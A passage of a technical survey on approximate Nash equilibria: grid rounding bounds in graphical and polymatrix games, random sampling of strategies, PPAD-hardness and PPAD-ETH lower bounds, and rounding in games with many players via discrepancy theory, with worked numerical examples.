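To choose the grid, Kearns and colleagues bounded the regret that rounding can cause when players have two actions. Let s = d + 1 be the number of players in a local game, including the player whose payoff it determines. The probability of a joint action is a product of s probabilities. If each changes by at most 1/k, and k is not too small, the product changes by at most (2s log₂ s)/k. They prove this by repeatedly splitting the product in half.

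The expected payoff is a sum over all 2^s joint actions. Kearns and colleagues charge each one the worst-case error, which multiplies the bound by 2^s. Regret compares two expected payoffs, so they double the result and get

regret ≤ 2^(s+2) · s · log₂ s / k.

With ten neighbours and ε = 0.1, k has to be about 3.1 million. (If the ten include the player, it is about 1.4 million.)

The exponential factor comes from adding up the errors. The probabilities of all joint actions sum to 1 both before and after rounding, so when some rise, others must fall, and they can't all be wrong by the maximum amount.

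Suppose each of ten neighbours opens with probability 0.5, and we change this to 0.51. The probability that all ten open rises from 0.00098 to 0.00119, while the bound for a single product allows a change of 0.66. Adding that bound over all 1,024 combinations of the neighbours' actions allows the expected payoff to change by 680, although payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one neighbour's strategy at a time, as in the general rounding argument, limits the change to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The largest change any payoff table can produce is about 0.025, which happens when a player earns 1 if at least six neighbours open and 0 otherwise.

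The logarithm is also unnecessary, because changing the s factors of a product one at a time shows that the product changes by at most s/k.

So the factor of 2^s came from the proof, and no game has an error that large. Errors do add up when a solver rounds each product separately, but TreeNash rounds the ten probabilities first and then multiplies them, so its products always form a proper distribution.

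### Ortiz's repair

Ortiz (2002), in *Approximation Bound Refinement of KLS* (Kearns, Littman and Singh), removed the exponential factor. If we write each original probability as the rounded one plus an error and multiply out the product, some terms contain the error of only one neighbour, multiplied by the rounded probabilities of all the others. Those probabilities add up to 1 when we sum over the others' actions. Let δ be the sum of the absolute errors over that neighbour's own actions. The neighbour's rounding then adds at most δ to the error in expected payoff, however many joint actions there are.

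Terms with the errors of two neighbours cost at most δ² for each pair, and so on. Together, all the terms come to at most

(1 + δ)^d − 1.

For ten neighbours and δ = 0.005, this is 0.051, hardly more than ten times δ.

The note dealt with two actions. Ortiz generalised it in *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014), a preprint that later became a journal article of the same name (2020). For m actions, a grid with

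k = 2md/ε

is fine enough for the grid profile nearest to any exact equilibrium to be an ε-Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's grid for ordinary games is almost the same, with n in place of d. Ortiz describes theirs as an independent rediscovery.

For two actions, ten neighbours and ε = 0.1, Ortiz's formula gives 400 steps, which is still about four times as many as needed. Like Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's proof, Ortiz's allows each probability to move by a full step. It also uses a simple inequality that leaves nearly half of ε unused, as the figure of 0.051 shows. The replacement argument avoids both losses and bounds the regret by dm/(2k), or d/k for two actions. Kearns (2007), in *Graphical Games*, states the same two-action bound and calls the one from 2001 "considerably worse".

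| Source | Bound on regret, two actions | Steps for ten neighbours, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues | 2^(s+2) · s · log₂ s / k, with s = 11 | about 3.1 million |
| Ortiz | 4d/k | 400 |
| Kearns | d/k | 100 |

Ortiz's theorem also lets players use different grids. Rounding a player's strategy mostly affects that player's neighbours, and the errors add up for a neighbour with many links. How fine a player's grid must be therefore depends on how many neighbours that player's neighbours have. In a star with one hub linked to ten outer players, each outer player needs 400 steps. The hub needs only 40, because it is each outer player's only neighbour.

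A coarser grid makes TreeNash much faster, but not fast enough for players with many neighbours. The algorithm tries every combination of grid strategies for a player and all the neighbours. With ten neighbours, each combination contains eleven probabilities, and the grid proposed in 2001 gives about 10⁷¹ combinations. A grid with 400 steps still gives 4 × 10²⁸, and one with 100 steps about 10²². Ortiz estimates that, for a fixed ε, the running time grows like 2^(d²) with the old grid and like d^d with the coarser one. The algorithm is polynomial in the size of the game, as Kearns and colleagues had described it, only if the number of neighbours stays bounded.

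The number of neighbours each player has affects the running time even when players don't randomise and no grid is needed. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026) gives a faster algorithm for finding pure equilibria on trees and tree-like networks. When players have many neighbours, the exponent in its running time is about a third smaller than in earlier work, but still grows in proportion to the number of neighbours.

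### Rounding the running totals as well

In some games we can avoid trying every combination of neighbours' strategies. In a polymatrix game, a player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs. Only this sum matters to the player, and many combinations give nearly the same sum.

Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, use this to process the neighbours one at a time. (An FPTAS is an approximation scheme whose running time is polynomial in the input size and 1/ε.) For each of a player's own actions, the algorithm keeps a running total of the expected payoffs from the neighbours already processed. If two combinations of strategies lead to the same totals, it needs to store only one of them. Exact totals would rarely coincide, so the algorithm rounds each neighbour's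 contribution to a payoff grid with step τ.

These errors add up. Suppose each of ten neighbours contributes 0.054 to a player's payoff from opening and 0.046 to the payoff from closing. With τ = 0.01, all of these round to 0.05, so both totals become 0.5. The true totals are 0.54 and 0.46, so rounding has removed a difference of 0.08. In general, each of d contributions can be off by up to τ/2. Regret compares two totals, so it can be off by up to dτ.

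Ortiz and Irfan divide ε into thirds, one for rounding probabilities and two for rounding payoffs, because the payoff error can raise the calculated regret of a good profile or lower that of a bad one. They choose the probability grid so that some grid profile near each exact equilibrium has a true regret of at most ε/3. They set τ to ε/(3d), so that rounding the payoffs changes any regret by at most ε/3. The algorithm accepts profiles whose calculated regret is at most 2ε/3, which ensures that it accepts the profile near the equilibrium. The true regret of an accepted profile may be up to ε/3 higher than the calculated one, so it is at most ε.

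The step for probabilities is ε/(6mR). Here R measures how much a player's payoff can vary in each two-player game, added up over all the neighbours. If every game has a range of 1/d, R is 1. If every game has a range of 1, R is d. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the grids have these sizes:

| Range of each two-player game | Neighbours | Probability steps | Payoff steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/d | 10 | 120 | 300 |
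| 1/d | 100 | 120 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 12,000 | 300,000 |

In the last two rows, the payoff grid also has to cover a wider range of totals, so its size grows with the square of d. More actions affect only the probability grid. With ten actions instead of two, the 120 steps in the first row become 600.

These grids are finer than the ones TreeNash needs for the same games, but Ortiz and Irfan's algorithm tries far fewer combinations. In the game in the first row, 40 probability steps are enough for TreeNash, but it still has to try about 5 × 10¹⁷ combinations for a player with ten neighbours. Ortiz and Irfan's algorithm handles one neighbour at a time, considering two probabilities and two running totals for each. That makes about 1.3 billion combinations per neighbour, or around 10¹⁰ for all ten.

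Their running time is n(md/ε)^O(m), where the exponent depends on the number of actions, m, instead of the number of neighbours. They compare the methods on a star with 101 players. If we ignore constant factors and set ε to 0.1, their formulas give about 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ steps for the original TreeNash and 10³⁰⁰ with Ortiz's grid, while the new method needs a polynomial number.

The scheme is fast only if the number of actions is fixed. A two-player game is a tree with a single link, and Chen and colleagues' hardness result rules out such a scheme for two players when the number of actions isn't fixed, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Tree Polymatrix Games* (2016) gives an algorithm that allows many actions, but its running time is slightly worse than polynomial and it needs an assumption about how the payoffs are scaled. Ortiz and Irfan's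 method may also be awkward in practice, because each step requires solving what *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* calls "a rather complicated" constraint problem.

Ortiz and Irfan extend the rounding idea to graphical games whose payoffs are not sums. They start with a player's full payoff table and average out one neighbour at a time, rounding the entries after each step. Averaging does not enlarge earlier errors, so each neighbour adds only one rounding error. If each rounding is off by at most ρ, ten neighbours cause an error of at most 10ρ, compared with 1,024ρ if we round the probability of every joint action separately.

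They conclude that this version also runs in polynomial time when the number of actions is fixed. Their count appears too low, because they treat the entries of a partly averaged table as if the algorithm could try them one by one. The algorithm has to store the whole table, and the number of possible rounded tables grows exponentially with the number of entries. Polymatrix games avoid this problem because the algorithm needs to store only one running total for each of the player's actions.

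## Sampling actions at random: error that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions

With two players, the general bound for rounding to a grid requires k = m/(2ε) steps, which is five million for a million actions and ε = 0.1. Rounding at random can require far fewer steps because most of the errors cancel.

The simplest random method draws k actions from a strategy and gives each action a probability equal to its share of the draws. An action that comes up three times in 50 draws gets probability 0.06. The result is a grid strategy with steps of 1/k, and it uses at most k different actions.

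### The zero-sum case

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta applied this method to general two-player games in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (2003). They credit Althöfer and, independently, Lipton and Young with the earlier result for zero-sum games, where the argument is shortest.

Suppose the row player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against every column. We draw k rows from it. Against any one column, the sampled strategy earns the average of k independent payoffs between 0 and 1, and the expected value of that average is at least v. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, says that the probability of falling ε or more below the expected value is at most e^(−2kε²). With m columns, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most m times as large, a step known as a union bound. So if

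m · e^(−2kε²) < 1, or equivalently k > ln m/(2ε²),

at least one possible draw gives a strategy that earns more than v − ε against every column. For ε = 0.1, 231 draws are enough with 100 columns and 691 with a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of columns adds only about 115 draws.

### When both players' strategies are sampled

In a general game we have to sample both strategies, and a player's regret depends on both samples. Lipton and colleagues proved that for every exact equilibrium and every k of at least 12 ln m/ε², some pair of k-draw strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium and gives each player a payoff within ε of their payoff in the exact equilibrium.

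Their proof divides ε into two halves, one for the payoffs of single actions and one for the player's own payoff. The payoff of an action depends only on the opponent's k draws, so it rises by ε/2 or more with probability at most e^(−kε²/2). The player's own payoff depends on both samples. Lipton and colleagues replace one strategy at a time and allow ε/4 for each replacement, which gives a failure probability of at most 4e^(−kε²/8). For two players with m actions each, the total is at most

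8e^(−kε²/8) + 2m · e^(−kε²/2).

At k = 12 ln m/ε², this equals 8/m^1.5 + 2/m⁵, which is below 1 when there are at least five actions. The printed proof counts the error in the player's own payoff again for every action, so its sum is below 1 only when there are at least 66.

The theorem also holds for smaller games. In *Approximate Nash Equilibria for Multi-player Games*, Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha replace Hoeffding's inequality with McDiarmid's, which applies to any quantity that no single draw can change by much. Changing one draw moves an expected payoff by at most 1/k, and they conclude that any k above 4 ln(2m + 2)/ε² is enough for two players. This threshold is below 12 ln m/ε² for every m ≥ 2.

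We can lower the number further by reusing the argument for grid rounding. The sampled strategies contain only actions that the players use in the exact equilibrium. So if sampling changes the payoff of every action by at most ε/2, the result is a well-supported ε-equilibrium, and we never have to bound the player's own payoff separately. A given action's payoff moves by more than ε/2 in either direction with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2), and the two players have 2m actions between them, so

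k > 2 ln(4m)/ε²

is enough.

Here is the k that each bound requires for ε = 0.1, in round figures:

| Actions per player | Direct rounding, m/(2ε) | Lipton and colleagues, 12 ln m/ε² | Hémon and colleagues, 4 ln(2m + 2)/ε² | Shorter argument, 2 ln(4m)/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 5,500 | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 8,300 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 11,100 | 4,000 | 2,100 |
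| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 16,600 | 5,800 | 3,000 |

With the original constant, sampling needs a smaller k than direct rounding only above about 1,800 actions. This threshold is about 560 actions with the constant of Hémon and colleagues, and about 280 with the shorter argument. The threshold rises as ε falls, because sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and direct rounding error in proportion to 1/k. At ε = 0.01, it is about 24,000 actions with the original constant.

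### What the logarithm depends on

The factor ln m comes from the union bound, which must cover every action a player might switch to. The factor disappears if we only want payoffs to stay close to those of the original profile and don't mind that a player could gain by deviating. Lipton and colleagues prove that 5/ε² draws are then enough, however many actions there are. For ε = 0.1, that is 500 draws. They suggest that two players might agree by treaty to use such a pair of strategies, since each could watch the other for violations.

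The opposite happens in the game where grid rounding looked worst. The column player there can bet on any 50 of the row player's 100 rows, which gives about 10²⁹ columns. Directly rounding the row player's strategy needs k = 500 to keep the column player's regret within 0.1, and this k depends on how many probabilities we round. The number of draws depends instead on how many columns could exploit the sampling error. The natural logarithm of 10²⁹ is about 67, so the shorter argument gives a bound of about 13,500 draws.

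All of these results guarantee that a good sample exists. Someone who already has an exact equilibrium can easily find one by drawing from it at random. By the shorter argument, about 920 extra draws at ε = 0.1 give a single random sample at least a 99% chance of success, and checking the sample's regrets takes little time. Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007) remove the randomness by replacing independent draws with walks on an expander, a sparse but well-connected network.

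### Searching through all the samples

Someone who doesn't have an equilibrium can try every possible sample. There are C(m + k − 1, k) ways to draw k actions from m when the order doesn't matter, and the search has to cover every pair of samples, one for each player. For each pair, we compute the regrets from the payoff table and stop when both are at most ε. Since k is proportional to (ln m)/ε², the running time is

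m^O((log m)/ε²).

For a fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of m but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^m. Lipton and colleagues knew of no earlier subexponential algorithm for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium. If the search runs to the end, it also finds an approximate version of every exact equilibrium, with nearly the same payoffs, so we can look for one with high payoffs for the players.

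With a million actions and ε = 0.1, the shorter bound gives each player about 10^9,000 possible samples, and the grid for direct rounding would contain about 10^1,170,000 strategies. Searching either set is infeasible. Even with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.5, each player has about 10^107 possible samples, although a simple algorithm immediately achieves that ε using at most two actions per player.

### Why some games need larger supports

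Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou note in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* that no method can guarantee an error below 0.5 in every game unless it considers supports larger than about log m. This limits how much drawing fewer actions can speed up the search. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi proved the bound with a random game, and Hémon and colleagues extended the proof to more players.

In a random game with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a separate fair coin toss decides which player wins each cell, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. A given row beats all five columns in a given set with probability 1/32, so the probability that none of the 1,000 rows does is (31/32)^1000, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. There are about 8.25 × 10¹² sets of five columns, so the probability that at least one set has no row that beats all five is at most about 0.13. The same bound holds with rows and columns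 exchanged. Therefore, with probability at least 0.73, for every set of five actions of either player, the opponent has an action that beats all five.

In such a game, suppose both players use at most five actions. Each could get 1 by switching to an action that beats everything the other plays. The two payoffs always sum to 1, so at least one player gets 1/2 or less and has a regret of at least 1/2. So no profile with supports this small is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1/2.

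For general m, the argument works as long as C(m, k) · (1 − 2^(−k))^m is below 1/2, which holds for k up to log₂ m minus a much smaller term. With a million actions, it rules out supports of up to 12. The sampling bound gives 127 draws for ε = 0.49, so the hardest games of that size need a support of between 13 and 127 actions.

A game can require large supports and still be easy to solve. The random game has a constant total payoff, so linear programming finds an exact equilibrium quickly, as in a zero-sum game. The example limits only methods that search through small supports.

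Some games have exact equilibria that use few actions. Lipton and colleagues show that if the column player's payoff table has rank r, the row player never needs more than r + 1 rows. The row player's equilibrium strategy determines the column player's expected payoff for each column. This list of payoffs is a weighted average of the rows of the column player's table, which all lie in an r-dimensional space. By Carathéodory's theorem, r + 1 of those rows are enough to produce the same average, so the row player can mix only those rows without changing the column player's expected payoffs.

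### PPAD-completeness when the slack shrinks with the game

Evidence that no algorithm can do much better has to come from complexity theory. The standard problem in PPAD is End-of-Line. Two circuits describe a huge network by computing the predecessor and successor of any node, and each node has at most one of each. We know one node where a line starts and have to find another endpoint. Another endpoint must exist because a line in a finite network has to end, but following the line could take exponentially many steps.

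*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) states that, by a result of Chen and colleagues, finding a 1/m-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with m actions per player is PPAD-hard. This slack is fairly large, 0.01 for a game with 100 actions. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both m and 1/ε would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

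At ε = 1/m, the sampling search would need around 2m² ln(4m) draws, many times the number of actions. Trying all 2^m supports for each player is faster and gives an exact equilibrium.

For a fixed ε, such as 0.01 in games of every size, PPAD-hardness would be surprising. The sampling search would then solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time, and researchers believe some of them take much longer. To show that a fixed ε is hard, they need an assumption about how long End-of-Line takes. The usual one is PPAD-ETH, which asserts that End-of-Line with circuits of total size M takes time

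2^(M/polylog M),

where polylog M stands for some fixed power of log M.

Aviad Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* proves a lower bound assuming PPAD-ETH. As Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) state it in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, there is a fixed ε above 0 for which no deterministic algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time m^O((log m)^(1−ξ)), for any ξ above 0. If PPAD-ETH holds, the log m in the exponent of the sampling search is almost unavoidable for that ε. The theorem can't extend to every ε below 1, because Li and Li's polynomial-time algorithm already achieves an ε below 1/3.

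### Why the exponent contains 1/ε²

Rubinstein's theorem concerns one fixed ε, but the search becomes much slower as ε falls. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the exponent by 100. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proves that this dependence on ε is also close to the best possible, assuming PPAD-ETH and a second conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD. No algorithm runs in time

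m^(((log m)/ε²)^(1−c))

for any fixed c above 0, if ε falls slowly towards zero as the game grows but stays well above 1/√m.

The proofs of both the older lower bounds and Golowich's compress a game with many players into a game with two. They start with a hard polymatrix game that has M players on each side of a network, two actions per player and at most three links each. In the two-player game, one player controls the left side and the other controls the right. Each chooses a block of b players on their side and an action for every player in it. Two random blocks are likely to share a link once b reaches about √M, for the same reason that two people in a small group are likely to share a birthday. Ignoring logarithmic factors, describing such a choice takes about √M bits, so the number of actions m in the two-player game is about 2^√M. Then M is about (log m)², and a running time of 2^M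 for the original game becomes m^(log m) for the two-player game.

For small ε, the blocks can be smaller. Two blocks then share b²/M links on average, and the part of the payoff that depends on the links shrinks in proportion. The equilibrium conditions of the original game can still be detected only if ε is below about b²/M, so b must be at least √(εM). This gives M ≈ (log m)²/ε and a lower bound of m^((log m)/ε). Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 the exponent is 100 log m in the lower bound and 10,000 log m in the sampling search.

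Golowich closes this gap by giving the two sides blocks of different sizes. Each of the left player's blocks contains h of the original players, and each of the right player's contains only t, with th close to M. The blocks can be arranged so that no pair shares more than a constant number of links. But a block of h players has 2^h combinations of actions, which would make the left player's list far too long.

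So Golowich lists only about 2^t of these combinations. They are spread out enough that the left player can mix them to imitate any strategies for the whole block, except that every probability is pulled towards 1/2. For t = 1, the list can be the rows of a Hadamard matrix (a square table of plus and minus ones with mutually orthogonal rows) and their negatives. A block of 1,024 players then needs 2,048 combinations instead of 2^1,024, and the differences from 1/2 shrink by a factor of only 32, the square root of 1,024.

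In general, the payoffs that encode the original game shrink to about √(t/h) = t/√M of their size. With M = 1,000,000 and t = 10, that is about 1%. Blocks of ten on both sides would have shrunk them to 0.01%. The game now tolerates an ε of about t/√M, so M is about (log m)²/ε², and 2^M becomes m^((log m)/ε²). Further actions let the right player punish the left player for neglecting some blocks or for choosing a mixture that doesn't correspond to real strategies. Golowich generated the results with an AI model, GPT-5.6-sol ultra.

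### The two assumptions

A two-player game made of blocks controls the original players' regret only on average, so a few of them may have large regret with little effect on the two new players. Golowich's proof therefore needs the original game to be hard to solve even when a small fixed fraction of its players may have large regret. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, named after the PCP theorem, a similar result for NP, provides this. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) states the conjecture for a kind of circuit: for some fixed tolerance, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fixed fraction of the gates.

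The original conjecture also requires a quasilinear reduction, which turns an End-of-Line problem of size M into a circuit with only M · polylog M gates. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) tracks how the size grows in a related reduction, from End-of-Line to such a circuit and then to a polymatrix game with three links per player. If the size grew to M² instead, a lower bound of 2^M would shrink to 2^√s for a game with s players, and Golowich's exponent would no longer match that of the sampling search.

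OpenAI proved PCP-for-PPAD, including the quasilinear reduction, in a preprint dated 25 September 2026. The preprint was one of 722 mathematical manuscripts released together in early October, which Fortnow (2026) described in *Open No More* the next day. Golowich's paper, dated 10 September, predates the proof and lists the statement as a conjecture. With the conjecture proved, the paper's lower bound depends only on PPAD-ETH.

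PPAD-ETH is still open. Proving it would also prove that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, End-of-Line could be solved in polynomial time, because a proposed endpoint can be checked in polynomial time.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

PPAD-ETH is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. ETH was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with v variables takes time 2^(δv) for some fixed δ above 0. Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs in October 2026 that ETH is false. Whether P equals NP remains unknown.

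Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^O(v log log v/√log v).

The new algorithm also applies to End-of-Line, because we can write "this node is another endpoint" as a 3-SAT problem with a few variables for each gate of the circuits. The number of variables is then proportional to M, so the algorithm finds an endpoint in time 2^O(M log log M/√log M). A version of PPAD-ETH that required time 2^(δM) would now be false.

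But PPAD-ETH requires only 2^(M/polylog M), which leaves ample room to divide the exponent by √log M. Deng and colleagues point out that the original statement already left this room. The saving is also very small. If we ignore the hidden constant, the exponent for a problem with 10¹⁰⁰ variables falls by a factor of less than 3. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) also illustrates how small it is. For several network problems whose solutions must be connected, a natural translation into 3-SAT needs about v log v variables for v nodes, and the extra logarithm cancels the whole gain.

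The lower bounds for games would also survive a polylog saving in the exponent, because Rubinstein's ξ and Golowich's c already allow for the loss of a small power of the exponent, which is larger than any polylog factor. Overturning these bounds through PPAD-ETH would require a much larger saving, such as an algorithm for End-of-Line that runs in time 2^(M^0.99).

The refutation does make PPAD-ETH somewhat less secure. A 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(v^0.99) would refute PPAD-ETH by the same translation, so anyone who accepts PPAD-ETH must also accept that the October algorithms cannot improve that far. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) reports that theorists disagree about whether such a weakened ETH is a reasonable assumption. It also notes that many algorithms had been proved optimal under ETH, and whether they are optimal is an open question again.

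One of these is a second theorem in Golowich's own paper, about free games. In a free game, a referee sends independent random questions to two cooperating players, and the problem is to estimate how often they can win. The theorem has the same 1/ε² in the exponent, but it assumes ordinary ETH, so its premise no longer holds. A repair looks possible, because the proof uses ETH only to exclude running times of the form 2^(M^(1−η)), and the weakened hypothesis would exclude those too.

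None of this makes any actual game easier to solve. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's proof for problems with a bounded number of conditions per variable, and found that its guaranteed running time beats trying every assignment only when the total number of variables and conditions, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Chen and colleagues' proof that the problem is PPAD-hard for ε = 1/m does not depend on any of these time hypotheses, so it would hold even if PPAD-ETH were false.

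## Games with very many players: when small errors add up and when they cancel

The general bound for rounding to a grid, (n − 1)m/(2k), grows with the number of players. With 1,000 players, two actions each and steps of 1/10, the bound is 99.9, although no regret can exceed 1. The grid needs steps of 1/9,990 to bring the bound down to 0.1.

Coarse rounding can leave players with large regrets in a game this size. Suppose 1,000 commuters each choose between driving over a bridge and taking the train. Driving pays 1 if at most 400 of the others drive, and 0 if more do, because the bridge then jams. The train pays 0.5. In one exact equilibrium, everyone drives with a probability of about 0.401, which makes a jam about as likely as not. If we round every probability to the nearest third, only about 333 people drive, the bridge almost never jams, and driving almost always pays 1. Each commuter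 still takes the train two times out of three and so has a regret of about 0.33.

The same coarse grid works well if we choose carefully which way to round each commuter's probability. Let 797 commuters drive with probability 1/3 and the other 203 with probability 2/3. The expected number of drivers is again 401, and no commuter's regret exceeds 0.002.

### Sampling with n players

Random sampling makes errors cancel without any knowledge of the game. For n players, the number of draws in Lipton and colleagues' theorem grows like n² log m, and Hémon and colleagues reduced this to n log m. Babichenko and Peretz and Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, reduced it much further. They prove that every game has an ε-Nash equilibrium on the grid for every

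k > 8(ln m + ln n − ln ε + ln 8)/ε².

With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, this number is about 9,600 for 1,000 players, only slightly less than direct rounding needs. For a million players, it is about 15,100, while direct rounding needs ten million.

In the proof, an action's payoff against the sampled strategies is an average over all the ways of combining one draw from each opponent. The combinations aren't independent, since each draw appears in many of them, but Babichenko and Peretz sort them into groups of k in which no draw appears twice. With two opponents and three draws each, one group pairs the first opponent's draws 1, 2 and 3 with the second opponent's draws 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Another pairs them with draws 2, 3 and 1.

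Each group then consists of k independent samples of the opponents' joint actions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the group's average differs from the true expected payoff by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/8). The overall average can be off by ε/2 only if at least a fraction ε/4 of the groups have errors that large, which has probability at most 8e^(−kε²/8)/ε. The number of players matters only at the last step, where the union bound covers n × m player-action pairs.

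Babichenko and colleagues also show that a random sample is unreliable with substantially fewer draws. If enough pairs of players play separate games, some pair will get an unlucky sample unless k grows with log n. They apply the theorem to experiments, where a researcher sees the players' actions but not their probabilities. The researcher can compute the regrets from the observed frequencies, and a few thousand rounds may be enough even with very many players. But no finite number of rounds can distinguish a profile that just meets a limit on regret from one that just exceeds it, so the test also needs some slack.

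The logarithm of n in k also slows the grid search. If the number of actions is fixed and N is the size of the payoff table, the search takes time N^O(log log log N). If k did not depend on n, it would take time polynomial in N.

### A game that defeats rounding

A natural way to look for such a k is to round each probability in an exact equilibrium up or down to a neighbouring grid point. Arieli and Babichenko constructed a two-action game in which every such rounding fails, in *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players* (2017).

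In the game, b pairs of players play matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and one member of the pair wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The remaining players are observers, one for every group of b of the 2b pennies players. An observer can decline to bet, for a payoff of 0.5, or bet that the number of heads in the group will be within √b of b/2. The payoff from betting is 1 if the bet is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

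In the only exact equilibrium, every pennies player shows heads with probability 1/2. The number of heads in a group then has a standard deviation of √b/2, so it falls within the window about 95% of the time, and every observer bets.

A grid with an odd k does not contain 1/2, so every pennies player has to move by at least 1/(2k), and at least b of the 2b players must move in the same direction. Some observer watches exactly b of those players, and that observer's expected number of heads shifts by at least b/(2k). If k is at most √b/4, the shift is at least 2√b, which puts the expected number at least √b, or two standard deviations, outside the window. The bet then succeeds less than 3% of the time, and an observer who keeps betting has a regret of about 0.47.

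The number of observers is close to 2^(2b), so b is roughly half of log₂ n. The argument rules out every odd k below √(log₂ n)/8, and a small change to the payoffs extends this to even k. No fixed k can guarantee a 0.1-Nash equilibrium next to every exact equilibrium.

But the required growth is extremely slow. If a win pays 1 and a loss 0, the coarsest odd grid on which even a single pair can keep both players' regrets below 0.1 has k = 7. The proof needs 784 pairs and about 10⁴⁷⁰ observers to make that grid fail.

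The grid does contain approximate equilibria further from the exact one. An observer's action affects no other player's payoff, so we can let the observers with lopsided groups stop betting, the opposite of what they do in the exact equilibrium. Arieli and Babichenko could neither prove nor disprove that some fixed k, depending only on ε and the number of actions, gives every game an ε-Nash equilibrium somewhere on the grid.

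### Letting a few players be dissatisfied

Very few observers have lopsided groups if we round half of the pennies players up and half down. In the game with k = 7, all but a vanishing fraction of the observers would still want to bet. Arieli and Babichenko show that something similar holds in every game. In an (ε, δ)-weak approximate Nash equilibrium, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the players have a regret of at most ε, while the others may have any regret. They prove that one exists on the grid for every

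k ≥ 32(ln 8 + ln m − ln ε − ln δ)/ε²,

which does not contain n.

The proof again draws k actions from each player's equilibrium strategy. With this k, any given player has a regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. On average over all possible samples, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the players are therefore satisfied, and at least one sample must reach the average. For two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 25,800. The sharper inequality in Babichenko and Peretz's proof would replace the 32 with an 8, which reduces this to about 6,500. With that constant, the bounds for two actions and ε = 0.1 are roughly:

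| Players | Direct rounding | Sampling, everyone satisfied | Sampling, 5% may be dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 9,600 | 6,500 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 15,100 | 6,500 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 20,600 | 6,500 |

With 1,000 players, the weak version allows 50 of them to have regrets of up to 1, and we cannot choose which 50. If they all switched to better actions, they could also make the outcome worse for the other 950. The weak version is more useful for predicting the behaviour of a crowd than for recommending a strategy to each member.

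### Balancing many groups at once

To satisfy everyone, we must round so that the errors nearly cancel in every group that some player cares about. If we write +1 for each player we round up and −1 for each player we round down, the signs in each group should add up to nearly zero. This is a problem in discrepancy theory. It has no good solution for the observers, because their groups include every possible set of b players. But József Beck and Tibor Fiala conjectured in 1981 that if no player belongs to more than t groups, some choice of signs keeps every group's sum below a constant times √t, however many players and groups there are.

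Arieli and Babichenko proved that a version of this conjecture is equivalent to a statement about rounding in a game they call majority matching pennies. The players form two sides, and each player faces a group of opponents from the other side. Players on one side win by matching the majority of their group of opponents, and players on the other win by differing from it. Each group has about t members, and each player belongs to about t groups. The game has an exact equilibrium in which every player tosses a fair coin.

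Suppose k is odd and we round every probability up from 1/2. If we count heads as +1 and tails as −1, the expected total in each group shifts by t/k, while its standard deviation is about √t. k would therefore have to grow like √t to keep the majority hard to predict. If we instead choose which probabilities to round up and which to round down using the signs that Beck and Fiala conjectured to exist, the shift is only a constant times √t/k, so a fixed k is enough.

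That conjecture is now a theorem. *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (2026) reports that Guo, Fang and Lu proved a more general conjecture in September 2026 and credited an AI research agent, Odin, with discovering the proof. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós Conjecture Slowly*, explains a later, elementary proof by Karingula and Lovett. The constant in Guo, Fang and Lu's proof is 3√(2π), or about 7.5. With this constant, k = 31 is enough for a regret of at most 0.1 on the unit scale, with any number of players, if every group has exactly t members, every player belongs to exactly t groups and t is large.

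We may not need to know all the groups in advance. In *Online Beck–Fiala Down to Logarithmic Sparsity*, Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2026) used ChatGPT 5.6 Pro to produce a proof for the case where we must choose each sign before seeing the next player's memberships. The sums still stay below a constant times √t with high probability if t is somewhat larger than the logarithm of the number of players.

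### When only the head count matters

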